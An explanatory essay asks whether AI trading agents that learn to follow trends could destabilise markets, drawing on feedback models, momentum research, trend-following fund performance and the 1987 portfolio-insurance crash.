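# Do AI agents that learn to follow trends destabilise their environment as traders can?

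## Trend-following, feedback and the point at which a market becomes unstable

Trend-following means acting in the direction of recent change. In a financial market, a trend-follower buys an asset whose price has been rising and sells one whose price has been falling. This is profitable only if recent changes tend to continue, which traders call momentum. Because momentum describes how prices move and trend-following describes how traders act, either can exist without the other. Extrapolation means forecasting that a recent change will continue. Someone who expects prices to rise next month because they rose this month is extrapolating, even if they never trade.

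Real prices show momentum. Kurth and Bouchaud (2025), in *Stationary Distributions of the Mode-switching Chiarella Model*, summarise evidence that price changes tend to continue over weeks to several months and to reverse over months to a few years.

Economists have worried about trend-followers since at least 1980, when Beja and Goldman published a model in which prices become unstable once trend-followers make up a large enough part of the market. When trend-followers buy, they raise the price, which leads them to buy more. Learned agents (AI systems whose behaviour comes from training, whether or not they keep learning in use) may destabilise a market as human traders can if training makes them follow trends, and perhaps other shared environments too.

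### Agents, prices and feedback

A policy is the rule, written or learned, that maps what an agent observes to what it does. "Take an umbrella if the sky is grey" is a policy, and so is "buy 100 shares if the price rose yesterday". Farmer and Joshi's *The price dynamics of common trading strategies* treats every trading strategy this way, as a function from past prices and other information to the number of shares the trader holds.

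Reward is the number that training is meant to increase. For a trading agent it is usually profit, and for a program that plays a video game it is the score. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that led to more reward become more likely. A commuter who tries several routes to work and comes to favour the quickest learns in roughly this way, without being taught the road network.

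Price impact is how far a given amount of buying or selling moves the price. Someone who buys one melon at a street market pays the marked price, but someone who buys every melon there will pay more for the last than for the first. In a liquid, or deep, market, even a large order moves the price little. Kurth, Majewski and Bouchaud (2025), in *Revisiting the Excess Volatility Puzzle Through the Lens of the Chiarella Model*, assume that the price change is proportional to the net order (all buying minus all selling). They consider this reasonable over months, though not within a day.

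An asset's fundamental value is what it is worth based only on the payments it is expected to produce. For a flat with tenants, that is the rent it is expected to bring in over the years, minus the costs. Investors who trade on fundamental value have to estimate it. A bubble is a sustained rise in price far above fundamental value.

A thermostat gives negative feedback. When the room cools, it turns on the heating, which brings the temperature back up. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker gives positive feedback, because it picks up the speaker's sound and the amplifier makes it louder on each pass until the system howls. Trend-followers add positive feedback to a market by buying when the price rises, which pushes it up further. Traders who buy below fundamental value and sell above it add negative feedback, since their trades push the price back towards that value.

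Positive feedback does not always cause instability. Whether it does depends on the loop gain, the further change that the agents' reaction causes per unit of initial change. Suppose a price rise of £1 prompts purchases that lift the price by another 50p. The loop gain is 0.5, so the next round adds 25p, and the additions soon become negligible. The agents amplify the disturbance, but it still dies out once something pulls the price back. In an unstable system, disturbances keep growing or oscillating until some limit stops them.

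### Four claims that often run together

The prediction that AI traders will learn to chase trends and destabilise the market contains several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim that an agent follows trends is only about its policy, so an experimenter can check it by showing the agent rising and falling prices and recording its orders.

An agent's orders alone cannot establish that profit is the reason it follows trends. The agent might buy after price rises because the text it learned from describes many people doing so, and lose money as a result.

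An agent that follows a trend amplifies it only if its trades move the price. A small agent in a deep market can follow every trend and barely affect the price. Amplification can also occur without trend-followers. For example, a lender who sells a borrower's shares once their price has dropped too far adds to the fall, whatever the lender thinks about trends. More volatile prices don't show that trend-followers are present either. Farmer and Joshi find that contrarians, who sell after rises and buy after falls, also make price changes more variable than the random shocks behind them.

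The final claim, that the result is unstable, is true only if the amplification passes a threshold. A market can contain a good deal of trend-following and amplification and still be well below that threshold.

### Three things that "innate" can mean

The claim about causes is also ambiguous. When people ask whether trend-following is innate in learned agents, they may mean any of three things.

Trend-following could be part of the learning rule. For example, Q-learning, a simple reinforcement-learning method, moves its estimate of an action's value towards the reward that action has just earned. If such updates inclined agents to buy whatever had recently risen, training would produce trend-followers in any market, including one where rises usually reverse.

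The agent could instead pick up the habit of following trends from its training data. A language model learns from human writing, including market commentary and investors' accounts of what they did, so it might extrapolate from the first price chart it sees, before it has earned any reward from trading.

An agent could also learn to follow trends because its environment rewards it. In a market with momentum, buying after a rise earns money, and a competent learner will find that out. In this case the habit isn't innate, since the same learner should become a contrarian in a market where prices reverse.

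Experiments can, at least in principle, distinguish whether an agent's trend-following comes from its environment, its learning rule or the text a language model was trained on. Retraining the agent in a market without momentum should remove a habit learned from the environment but not one produced by the learning rule. Testing a language model before it trains on any trades shows which habits it already had from text. The remedies also differ, since changing the reward does little about a habit learned from text.

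In practice the sources can be hard to separate. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found that more capable language models behave more alike as traders, even after allowing for their common response to the gap between price and value. They offer two possible explanations but do not establish the mechanism. Models that learn from overlapping data with similar objectives may pick out the same features of a situation, or tuning on human preferences, which is a form of reward, may push them towards the same responses.

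### A small model of the threshold

A model with two kinds of trader is enough to show where amplification turns into instability. Take one asset with a fixed fundamental value, and let x(t) be the gap between price and value at step t. Trend-followers buy in proportion to the latest rise and sell in proportion to the latest fall. Value traders buy in proportion to how far the price lies below value, and sell in proportion to how far it lies above. A dealer fills all the orders and moves the price in proportion to the net order. The gap then follows

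x(t+1) = x(t) + G[x(t) − x(t−1)] − K x(t)

where G is the loop gain of the trend-followers and K is the pull of the value traders. This is an illustration and leaves out nearly everything about real markets, but it is a close relative of the models that economists have built since Beja and Goldman.

Suppose a chance purchase pushes the price 1 above value after a period with no gap. The table shows the gap at later steps for K = 0.1 and three values of G.

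| Step | G = 0 | G = 0.5 | G = 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.46 | 2.90 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 1.34 | 3.60 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1.15 | 4.01 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 4.06 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.22 | −1.20 |
| 15 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −6.66 |

Without trend-followers, the gap between price and value shrinks by a tenth at each step. With G at 0.5, trend-followers add 0.5 after the initial rise of 1, value traders take off 0.1, and the gap grows to 1.4. It peaks at 1.46 and then dies out. With G at 1.1, the price climbs to about 4 above value, then falls to more than 6.5 below it, and the swings keep growing.

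To find where one behaviour gives way to the other, try a solution in which the gap is multiplied by the same factor z at every step. Substituting x(t) = z^t into the equation leaves a quadratic:

z² − (1 + G − K)z + G = 0

Every disturbance dies out if both roots are smaller than 1 in size, and otherwise some disturbance persists or grows. The product of the roots is G, so if G is 1 or more, at least one root has size 1 or more. G must therefore be below 1 for every disturbance to die out.

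When the roots are complex, as they are for G = 0.5 and G = 1.1 in the table, both have size √G, so the amplitude of the swings is multiplied by √G at each step. At G = 0.5 the amplitude shrinks by about 29% a step. At G = 1.1 it grows by about 5% a step, and since a swing from peak to trough takes about ten steps, each extreme is about 1.6 times as large as the one before.

When the roots are real, both must lie between −1 and 1. For that, the left-hand side of the quadratic has to be positive at z = 1, where it equals K, and at z = −1, where it equals 2 + 2G − K. (With G below 1 this is also sufficient, because two roots beyond the same end of the interval would have a product above 1.) For trend-followers with G of zero or more, the conditions are therefore

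G < 1 and 0 < K < 2 + 2G

The same equation appears in machine learning. Engineers speed up the training of neural networks by adding a fraction of the previous adjustment to each new one, which they call momentum in a different sense of the word. *Why Momentum Really Works* (Goh, 2017) gives the same range, with the carried-over fraction in place of G and the step size times the curvature of the problem in place of K.

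Engineers use the method because it helps, and the table shows how. By step 10 the gap is smaller with G = 0.5 than with no trend-followers, because once the price has turned, trend-followers sell along with everyone else and push it back to value faster. They can even steady a market in which value traders overreact. With K = 2.5 and no trend-followers, the gap runs 1, −1.5, 2.25 and keeps growing in size, but with trend-followers at G = 0.5 it runs 1, −1, 0.5, 0 and dies out.

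Wang (2014), in *Dynamical Models of Stock Prices Based on Technical Trading Rules Part II*, uses the case with no value traders (K = 0) to argue that economists are wrong to call trend-followers inherently destabilising. When the gain G is below 1, the logarithm of the price settles at a new level, and the total move is the original shock multiplied by 1/(1 − G). Wang regards this as quite stable, since prices only move from one level to another. The argument is sound but incomplete, because a market with a gain below 1 can still turn a small piece of news into a very large move. The multiplier is 2 at G = 0.5, 10 at G = 0.9 and 100 at G = 0.99.

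In Wang's fuller model, traders follow small trends and turn against large ones. Near the point of instability, prices become sensitive to the traders' strength. In simulations that began with a 1% jump from a price of 10, raising that strength by 0.2% increased the final price from about 41 to about 72.

The small model assumes that value traders go on buying for as long as the price stays below value, which makes them look more stabilising than they would be in practice. Farmer and Joshi point out that such traders can build up holdings without limit, which no real investor could afford. If they instead hold a position in proportion to the mispricing, they have to sell as the gap closes, and those sales push the price away from value again. In Farmer and Joshi's version, the price then never fully returns to value. When trend-followers also hold positions, and judge the trend over the shortest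 window, the market is still stable only if their gain is below 1. Value traders on their own also destabilise the market if their gain exceeds 1.

### Beyond the threshold, and how near real markets come

In the linear model the swings grow for ever, but real trend-followers run out of money or lose their nerve. Kurth and Bouchaud study a model, dating back to Chiarella in 1992, in which trend-followers' demand levels off as the trend strengthens. Past the threshold, the price no longer settles at value but oscillates around it in a repeating cycle of over- and underpricing. The size of the cycle depends on where demand levels off.

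Kurth and colleagues fitted this kind of model to monthly prices of 27 share indices, government bonds, commodities and currencies, with some records going back to about 1800. Their counterpart of G is the weight of trend-followers in the market multiplied by the steepness of their response, and it is below 1 for every asset. In their model, the value traders' pull raises the threshold for instability above 1, by an amount that differs between assets. For US shares, the fitted weight is 0.076 and the steepness is 4.168, which gives a gain of about 0.32, and the threshold is about 1.14. By Wang's formula, a gain of 0.32 would amplify a shock to about one and a half times its size if value traders did nothing. Live cattle have the largest gain, 0.84, with a very wide margin of error, but the value traders' pull is also strongest there and raises the threshold to about 2.35.

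So on average, trend-followers seem to amplify price moves without making markets unstable. This conclusion needs caution because each estimate is a single average over an asset's whole history, in monthly steps, and an average of 0.32 is compatible with short episodes far above 1.

The other reason is that Kurth and colleagues later rejected this version of their model, because in several markets the gap between price and value clusters on both sides of zero, which they took to be impossible with a gain below 1. They prefer a version in which value traders hardly react to small gaps and react strongly to large ones. For six of the seven share indices, the fitted pull towards value is slightly negative when the price is near it. This violates the condition on K, and a small gap tends to widen until it is large enough for value traders to react strongly. In simulations with the fitted numbers,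 all seven indices are more often clearly over- or underpriced than priced about right.

Kurth and Bouchaud later showed that random shocks can make prices cluster on both sides of value even where the same model without shocks would settle, which had been thought impossible. The earlier rule that this cannot happen is still roughly right when trend signals are quick compared with the value traders' pull, as in most of the fitted markets. Either way, persistent mispricing is different from instability, and a market with a low G can still have a weak K and the long mispricing that comes with it.

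### Many copies of one policy

G describes trend-followers as a group, but separate agents make it up. In the price rule of Farmer and Joshi, the change in the logarithm of the price is the sum of everyone's orders divided by the market's liquidity. With orders in proportion to the latest price change, the gains simply add:

G = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / L

Here g₁ is the number of shares agent 1 buys per unit of price rise, and L is the number of shares needed to move the price by one unit. Contrarians have a negative g, so they reduce the total.

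Suppose that each copy of a policy adds 0.01 to G, and that K is 0.1. With one copy in the market, a shock of 1 leaves a gap of 0.91 after one step, compared with 0.90 without the agent. Hardly any test would detect the difference. With 50 copies, G is 0.5 and the gap rises to 1.46 before it fades. With 110 copies of the same policy, G is 1.1 and the swings grow without end.

The same arithmetic applies to microphones on a stage. Each time the number of open microphones doubles, sound engineers can use about 3 decibels less amplification before the system howls with feedback, even though the individual microphones haven't changed.

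The sum is largest when agents react to the same trend at the same time. Copies of one model do not spread their orders out the way traders who measure trends over different periods do. Crowding occurs when many agents hold the same positions or use the same rule at once. The similarity Ross and colleagues found among capable language models suggests that crowding could arise even between models from different companies.

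If every new agent also brings new liquidity, L grows along with N. Ross and colleagues build this into their simulated market, where the price responds to the net order divided by the number of agents. Under that rule, stability depends on the share of agents that follow trends rather than on their number. If G would be 1.1 in a market where every agent uses the same policy, it is 0.55 when half the agents use that policy and the rest ignore trends. Liquidity can also fall while the agents stay the same. The fifty copies that were stable at G = 0.5 cross the threshold if market depth falls by more than half.

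A test of a single agent can therefore measure g, which is needed to calculate G. But the answer also depends on how many similar agents are trading, how deep the market is and how strongly value traders pull prices back toward value, and the test doesn't measure these. Ross and colleagues similarly argue that evaluating language models one at a time cannot reveal what they do together. With learned agents, even g may change after the test. It came from training on a particular market's prices, and it can shift if many copies keep learning in a market that their own orders move.

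## Trend-following funds: their long-run profits, their crashes and their effect on prices

Some investment funds follow trends by a written rule. A program measures past returns and calculates what to buy and sell, and the managers seldom overrule it. Nobody trains these programs by trial and error, so we can't tell from their record whether a learned agent would start following trends. But we can see from it how profitable trend-following has been, and get some idea of what happens to prices when billions of dollars follow similar rules.

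### Two ways to follow a trend

One strategy is to rank shares against one another. Suppose an investor ranks ten shares by their returns over the past six months. The best, A, has gained 40% and the worst, J, has lost 30%. The investor buys £1,000 of A and sells £1,000 of J short, which means borrowing the shares, selling them and buying them back later. Over the next six months the whole market falls, and A loses 5% while J loses 12%. The investor loses £50 on A and gains £120 on J, a profit of £70. The profit depends on A doing better than J, not on the market rising.

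Jegadeesh and Titman (1993), in *Returns to Buying Winners and Selling Losers*, studied shares listed on the New York and American stock exchanges between 1965 and 1989. Each month they sorted the shares into ten groups by past return, bought the top group and sold the bottom group short. They tested 32 versions of this strategy, using ranking and holding periods of three, six, nine and twelve months, with and without a week's gap between ranking and buying. All made money on average, and the profit was statistically significant in 31. The version with six months for both periods earned about 1% a month. The most profitable version, which ranked shares over twelve months, waited a week and held them for three months, earned 1.49% a month.

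The other strategy is based on each market's own past return. Funds usually run it with futures, contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now, because these make it as easy to bet on a fall as on a rise. Suppose wheat futures have risen 15% over the past year and government bond futures have fallen 6%. A fund following this strategy buys wheat futures and sells bond futures. Wheat prices swing about four times as much as bond prices, so the fund puts, say, £100,000 in wheat against £400,000 in bonds. Over the next month wheat falls 2% and bonds fall 1%. The fund loses £2,000 on wheat and gains £4,000 on bonds, then checks the past year's returns again.

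Moskowitz, Ooi and Pedersen (2012), in *Time series momentum*, tested this rule on 58 futures and similar contracts on share indices, currencies, commodities and government bonds. Their position in each market was

position = (sign of the past 12-month return) × 40% / σ

where σ is the market's recent volatility, expressed as a yearly figure. Returns tended to continue for up to a year and then partly reversed. The combined portfolio did best when markets moved to extremes. That fits the rule, because if every market falls for long enough the fund ends up short in all of them, whereas the share-ranking strategy always holds as much long as short.

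### How long the profits last

Jegadeesh and Titman also followed each portfolio for three years after forming it, and repeated this on older data. The table shows the average cumulative return of the winners minus that of the losers, with stocks ranked by their returns over the previous six months.

| Period | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1927–1940 | −10.1% | −32.4% | −40.8% |
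| 1941–1964 | +5.8% | +0.5% | −0.3% |
| 1965–1989 | +9.5% | +5.6% | +4.1% |

In the two later periods, most or all of the first year's gain disappears if the investor holds the positions beyond the first year. The authors were cautious about the reversal in the 1965–1989 data because it isn't statistically significant and all of it happens in January. The strategy lost nearly 7% in the average January and made money on average in every other month. In the 1930s the strategy lost money.

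The longest record of the futures strategy is in *A Century of Evidence on Trend-Following Investing*, where Hurst, Ooi and Pedersen simulated a mix of one-, three- and twelve-month trend rules back to 1880. They found positive average returns in every decade. The rules also did well in eight of the ten worst periods for an investor with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds. The returns are simulated because most of the futures contracts didn't exist for most of that time. The three also worked with AQR, a firm that sells trend-following funds.

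One reason to discount such results is that anyone who tries enough rules on old data will find one that would have worked. Jegadeesh and Titman give the example of Levy, who reported a profitable rule in 1967 after examining 68. Jensen and Bennington then tested it on mostly new data and found that it did no better than buying and holding. Momentum has held up on new data better than most patterns. According to the investment firm Alpha Architect, later researchers replicated Jegadeesh and Titman's 1993 result in other countries and other kinds of asset.

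The other reason applies to the futures strategy, which Kim, Tse and Wald reran. They argued that most of its profit came from sizing positions by volatility. Without that sizing, the monthly return left after allowing for standard risks drops from 1.27% to 0.41%, according to the abstract reproduced in Quantpedia's *Deconstructing the Time-Series Momentum Strategy*. They concluded that the unscaled strategy was not clearly better than buying and holding the same contracts. So the evidence that trends continue is stronger than the evidence that following them in futures reliably earns high returns.

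### Momentum crashes

The share-ranking strategy's worst losses come when the market suddenly recovers after a steep fall. In July 1932, after a six-month fall of 40%, Jegadeesh and Titman's equally weighted index of shares rose 43%, and their strategy lost 40%. In August the index rose another 66% and the strategy lost 68%. Together, the two months would have turned £100 into about £19.

Daniel and Moskowitz studied these episodes in *Momentum Crashes* (2016), using US shares from 1927 to 2013. Almost all the losses came from short positions in past losers, which rose far more than past winners when the market recovered. In July and August 1932, the losers rose by 232% and the winners by 32%. From March to May 2009, as markets recovered from the financial crisis, the losers rose by 163% and the winners by 8%.

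A share that has dropped from £10 to £1 shows why. The company may be close to bankruptcy. An investor who sells £1,000 of the shares short can gain at most £1,000, but will lose £2,000 if the company survives and the price recovers to £3. Daniel and Moskowitz compare the losers to options, because their price has little further to fall but could rise a great deal. After a long fall in the market, many of the losers are companies like this, while the winners are mostly steady businesses whose shares rise less in a recovery.

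Investors can therefore recognise the conditions for a crash beforehand. The market has fallen, usually over a couple of years, and volatility is high. The crash comes when the market rebounds, and nobody knows in advance when that will be. Daniel and Moskowitz found that an investor who reduced the position under the warning conditions and increased it in calm times could roughly double the strategy's return per unit of risk.

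The crash could have happened this way without momentum traders causing it. The rebound in 1932 would have hurt anyone who had shorted nearly bankrupt companies, whether or not there were enough of them to move the price.

### The funds in 2025 and 2026

Trend-following funds, also called managed futures funds or commodity trading advisers, had a disappointing, though not disastrous, 2025. *Trend followers search for answers after a year to forget* (Mannix, 2025) reported that they were looking for ways to make the strategy less vulnerable to reversals. The one- and two-year returns in *Battle of the Trend Following Indexes* (Aussie Turtles, 2026) imply that the SG Trend Index, a standard measure of large trend-following funds' performance, gained about 4% in the twelve months to October 2025.

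The next year was much better. By the end of September 2026, a broader index of managed futures funds had gained 14.34%, its fourth-best first nine months in 29 years, according to Institutional Investor's *Systematic Hedge Funds Deliver Near-Record Returns in September*. Much of the profit came from bonds. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from around 4% at the end of February to above 5.2%, according to Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds cash in as global bond sell-off drives rates volatility*. Bond prices fall when yields rise, so funds that had sold bonds short gained for months. One Graham Capital fund was up more than 31%.

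Several trends then reversed together in October. Bonds rallied, while shares, grains and copper lost some of their earlier gains. The 95 trend-following programmes that Brennan (2026) tracked in *Rising Stars and Trend Titans* lost 1.87% on average, and fewer than a quarter made money. The best gained 8.15% and the worst lost 10.77%, so the programmes evidently did not all hold the same positions.

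Brennan (2026) reported in *THIS WEEK IN TREND* that share-index futures fell by an average of 8.47% in one week of November and rose by 5.22% in the next. Funds that measure trends over short periods may have sold after the fall and then lost money in the rebound, though Brennan had no data on positions to confirm this. By 27 November the SG Trend Index was down an estimated 2.85% for the month but still up 11.15% for the year.

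Over the two months the index lost about 4%, about as much as the US share market. The S&P 500 fell 0.87% in October, according to Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn't Escape the AI Slump in October*, and 3.2% in November, according to The Business Times' *European shares log modest November loss on AI concerns* (2026). Share-ranking strategies also did badly. Institutional Investor reported that momentum in shares reversed in October as investors abandoned crowded bets on AI companies, and that funds designed to be independent of the market had their worst October on record.

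These are ordinary losses for the strategy. A two-month fall of 4% in the S&P 500 is much smaller and shorter than the bear markets that came before the rebounds of 1932 and 2009.

### Why trends might continue

Economists disagree about why momentum exists, and the answer affects whether trend-followers do harm. A trader who buys after a rise moves the price towards the asset's value if prices react too slowly to news, but away from it if the trend comes from overreaction.

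Some of the evidence that investors react slowly to news comes from share returns around earnings announcements. Jegadeesh and Titman studied the three days around each announcement between 1980 and 1989. In the first six months after shares were ranked by past returns, past winners beat past losers by an average of more than 0.7% over those three days. Good news about companies whose shares had already risen still surprised investors, which shouldn't happen if the earlier rise had fully allowed for it. Hong, Lim and Stein later found that momentum is stronger in smaller companies and in those that few analysts follow, where news probably travels more slowly.

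The same earnings data contain evidence of overreaction. From about the eighth month to the twentieth, the past losers did better than the past winners around earnings announcements, as if investors had become too hopeful about the winners. In 1998, Daniel, Hirshleifer and Subrahmanyam proposed that investors who trust their own judgement too much grow even more confident when later news agrees with them and ignore news that doesn't. These investors would keep pushing the price in the same direction until disappointing results brought it back.

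Economists who think markets are efficient prefer a third explanation, that momentum profits are payment for taking risk. The simplest version, in which the risk is market risk, fails because Jegadeesh and Titman found that the losers were more sensitive to the market than the winners, which gave the combined position negative exposure to the market. A better version treats the ordinary profits as compensation for occasional crashes. But Daniel and Moskowitz's finding counts against this version, because investors who could see the dangerous conditions coming could have avoided much of the risk and kept most of the reward.

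### How sensible traders produce an overshoot

*A Unified Theory of Underreaction, Momentum Trading, and Overreaction in Asset Markets* (Hong and Stein, 1999) combines slow reaction and overreaction in a single model. It is the most useful of these theories for thinking about learned agents, because its trend-followers follow trends to make money rather than from a psychological urge to chase prices.

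Hong and Stein's model has two groups of traders. "Newswatchers" trade on news about the company, but each piece of news reaches them gradually, and they don't use the price to work out what others know. If they were alone in the market, the price would climb slowly to its proper level and stop there. Momentum traders see only the latest price change. They buy in proportion to it, hold for a fixed time and sell. They choose how strongly to respond, and as long as news spreads slowly, the most profitable choice is to buy after rises.

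With made-up numbers, the model's price rule works as follows. Good news is worth 100p a share, and newswatchers take in a quarter of it each month for four months. Each month a new set of momentum traders buys enough to lift the price by 0.3p for every penny of the previous month's rise, and sells three months later. The price in month t is then

P(t) = V(t) + 0.3 × [P(t−1) − P(t−4)]

where V is the value of the news that newswatchers have taken in so far. The bracket adds up the three monthly price changes to which the current holders responded. All figures in the table are in pence, and prices are measured from the level before the news.

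| Month | V | Price | Profit per share for momentum traders who buy now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25 | 25.0 | none buy yet |
| 2 | 50 | 57.5 | +73.3 |
| 3 | 75 | 92.3 | +29.7 |
| 4 | 100 | 127.7 | −18.8 |
| 5 | 100 | 130.8 | −36.4 |
| 6 | 100 | 122.0 | −32.9 |
| 7 | 100 | 108.9 | they now sell short |
| 8 | 100 | 94.4 | they now sell short |
| 9 | 100 | 89.1 | they now sell short |

In months 2 and 3 the momentum traders help by bringing the price close to 100p sooner than the newswatchers would have. But their buying also pushes the price up, which attracts the next set of buyers. By month 4 the newswatchers have all the news, and the price is already 28p too high. Momentum traders keep buying because last month's rise looks just like the earlier ones. After the price turns, their selling drives it below 100p before it eventually settles at 100p.

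Those who buy in months 4, 5 and 6 lose money because earlier buyers pushed the price up and then sold. Hong and Stein treat this as an externality, a harm, such as pollution, that people do to others and have no reason to take into account. A buyer can't avoid being late, because the rule depends only on the price, and the same rise can come at the beginning of a trend or near its end.

The habit survives all the same. Weighted by the number of shares each set of traders buys, the gains in the table exceed the losses, so someone who always followed the rule would come out ahead. If a program learned the rule from its own profits, nothing in its reward would register the harm to later buyers. (De Long and co-authors had already described how better-informed speculators might start a trend on purpose to sell to those who follow it.)

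The overshoot here is amplification, since the swings die out. The response at which they would stop dying out depends on how long traders hold. With three-month holdings, it is about 0.62p per penny, compared with the 0.3p assumed here. If each set of traders sold after one month, it would be 1p, as in the small model with G and K, because fewer traders would be holding at once.

### Whether the funds destabilise prices

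If Hong and Stein are right, a modest number of trend-followers should speed prices towards value and a large number should push them past it. Lou and Polk tested this for US shares in *Comomentum*. They couldn't observe how much money was invested in the strategy, so they inferred it from how closely shares moved together. When many investors buy the same winners and sell the same losers at the same time, the prices of those shares should be more correlated than their businesses and the general market can explain. Lou and Polk measured this extra correlation over the period used to rank the shares, then looked at the returns that followed.

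Momentum profits lasted when the correlation between the shares was low, which suggests that traders were correcting a slow reaction. When the correlation was high, the profits later reversed strongly, as would happen if crowding had pushed prices too far. This is the best evidence that the same strategy can stabilise or destabilise prices depending on how many people use it. The evidence is indirect, because other causes, such as news about one industry, could also make the shares move together.

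Crowding should also limit itself to some extent. *How market ecology explains market malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2021) simulates a market of value investors, trend-followers and traders who buy and sell more or less at random. Each strategy's returns generally fell as more money was invested in it. An overcrowded strategy should therefore lose capital until the market becomes efficient.

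In their simulations this happened only slowly and unevenly, because luck makes it hard to tell which strategies are profitable. Aussie Turtles gives the SG Trend Index a Sharpe ratio (return above cash divided by volatility) of 0.50 since 2020. At that ratio it takes about 16 years of returns to be reasonably confident that a strategy makes money at all. Investors who can't tell a decline in profits from bad luck are slow to respond to it, so prices in the simulated market spent long periods away from value.

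There is less evidence on actual trades, but it is more reassuring. Moskowitz and colleagues found that speculators in futures profit from trends at the expense of hedgers, such as farmers or airlines that trade to protect themselves against price changes. Because hedgers take the other side, speculators who want to buy are less likely to find no sellers. In *Speculators, Prices, and Market Volatility*, Brunetti, Büyükşahin and Harris used confidential records that identified the types of trader in US futures markets between 2005 and 2009. They reported that hedge funds traded in the direction of price changes but tended to reduce volatility, even during strong trends. Many hedge funds don't follow trends, so this isn't a clean test of trend-following, but it is evidence against the idea that such trading is destabilising in general. It is also consistent with Kurth and colleagues' finding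 that fitted gains were well below 1 in most markets.

There are hints that buying past winners raises their prices in some cases. Jegadeesh and Titman's strategy made money in 24 of 25 Aprils, gaining 3.33% on average. They suggested that companies paid money into their pension funds before a mid-April tax deadline, and that fund managers who favoured past winners then bought more of them. If so, ordinary investment flows were large enough to move the winners' prices, at least for a few weeks.

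The sell-off of November 2026 shows how little anyone knows about these flows as they happen. The trading firm Citadel Securities estimated that on 20 November, when the S&P 500 fell 3.6%, trend-following funds held their most bearish positions since April 2025. They then bought $13.5 billion of shares on 23 November, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities sees US equity rebound as hedge funds rebuild exposure*. Trend-followers would be expected to be short after a fall and to buy into a recovery. But on 25 November Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility* reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that these funds would sell about $68 billion of shares worldwide over the next five trading days. By early December Citadel Securities' model indicated that they were buying instead. The two firms' estimates differ even in direction, though they may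 cover different markets, and both come from models of what the funds ought to be doing rather than from records of their trades.

On either estimate, trend-followers were not the largest mechanical sellers. Volatility-control funds, which hold fewer shares when prices swing more, had sold about $400 billion since mid-October. Their rule doesn't depend on whether prices are rising or falling, but a sharp fall increases volatility, so they sell alongside the trend-followers, much as portfolio insurers did in October 1987.

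## October 1987 and August 2007: when many funds traded by the same rules

In the 1980s many American pension funds wanted to own more shares without risking a large loss. Specialist firms sold them portfolio insurance, a rule for moving money out of shares as prices fell and back in as they rose. Despite the name, the protection came entirely from selling in time, and nobody promised to pay for a fund's losses.

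### A rule that sells as prices fall

Suppose a pension fund has £100 million and never wants to have less than £70 million. Under a simple version of the rule, it holds shares worth three times the gap between its total assets and that floor. The gap is £30 million, so the fund holds £90 million in shares and £10 million in cash. If share prices drop by 10%, its shares are worth £81 million and the gap shrinks to £21 million. The fund can now hold only £63 million in shares, so it sells £18 million. After another drop of 10%, it sells a further £12.6 million.

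In general, if a fund holds m times the gap and prices fall by a fraction r, the amount it sells, as a fraction of what its shares were worth before the fall, is

(m − 1) × r

With m = 3, a 10% fall leads to the sale of a fifth of the shares held. The programs of 1987 used the mathematics of stock options instead, with similar results. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), known as the Brady Commission, reported that a typical program called for selling more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall.

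The rule loses money whenever the market falls and then recovers. If prices return to their starting point after the first fall, the fund in the example has only £98 million, because it missed the rise on the £18 million of shares that it sold. The insured fund sells to limit its losses, whatever it expects prices to do next, and accepts the missing £2 million as the cost of protection. A trend-following fund that sold after the same fall would have been hoping to profit from a further one, and would count the £2 million as a failed bet. The investor George Soros made a similar distinction after the crash in *Brady Commission Should've Stressed Market Stability*, which lists portfolio insurance among "trend-following devices", separately from trend-following speculation.

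However, the motive doesn't affect the price. An insured fund sells in proportion to the latest fall, as the trend-followers do in the small model with G and K, so its orders also add to the loop gain G.

### The week of the crash

By October 1987 insured funds held between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares, and the total had more than quadrupled that year. Prices began to fall on Wednesday 14 October, after the government announced a larger trade deficit than investors expected and members of Congress proposed ending tax breaks for company takeovers. By the close on Monday 19 October the Dow Jones index of large American companies had fallen 31%, with a drop of 22.6% that day alone. The table gives the Brady Commission's figures for portfolio insurers' sales. The percentages leave out trades by the futures market's own dealers.

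| Day | Change in the Dow (points) | Insurers' sales of futures | Insurers' share of futures sales | Insurers' sales of shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wed 14 Oct | −95 | $0.5bn | 14% | no figure |
| Thu 15 Oct | −57 | $1.0bn | 19% | $0.3bn |
| Fri 16 Oct | −108 | $2.1bn | 26% | $0.6bn |
| Mon 19 Oct | −508 | $4.0bn | 43% | $1.7bn |
| Tue 20 Oct | +102 | $2.8bn | 38% | $0.7bn |

The insurers mostly sold futures on a share index because this was quicker and cheaper than selling hundreds of different shares. When their sales pushed futures below the price of the shares, other firms bought the cheap futures and sold the shares, which spread the fall from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York.

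The insurers also fell behind, and by Friday evening they had sold less than $4 billion of the at least $12 billion in shares that their programs required. Over the weekend one client learned that it should sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could predict these sales, and some sold first, hoping to buy back at a lower price. On Monday one insured fund sold almost $1.1 billion of shares in 13 batches, but the insurers as a group sold only a small fraction of what their formulas required.

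Any one fund could probably have followed the rule alone without much trouble. The Commission blamed an "illusion of liquidity". Because the market could absorb each fund's orders on ordinary days, each fund assumed it could also sell in a crash, when all the others would be selling too.

### How much of the fall the insurers caused

The Brady Commission concluded that bad news started the fall, and that portfolio insurers, a few mutual funds and the traders who sold ahead of them turned it into a crash. The futures regulator, the CFTC (1988), disagreed. It doubted that portfolio insurance and trading between the futures and stock markets had fed on each other in a downward spiral. It thought such a spiral could explain at most a brief, limited adjustment between futures and share prices, which resulted from the general fall and did not cause it. The GAO, which audits the US government for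 Congress, blamed a combination of economic, political, psychological and trading factors in its *Preliminary Observations on the October 1987 Crash* (1988).

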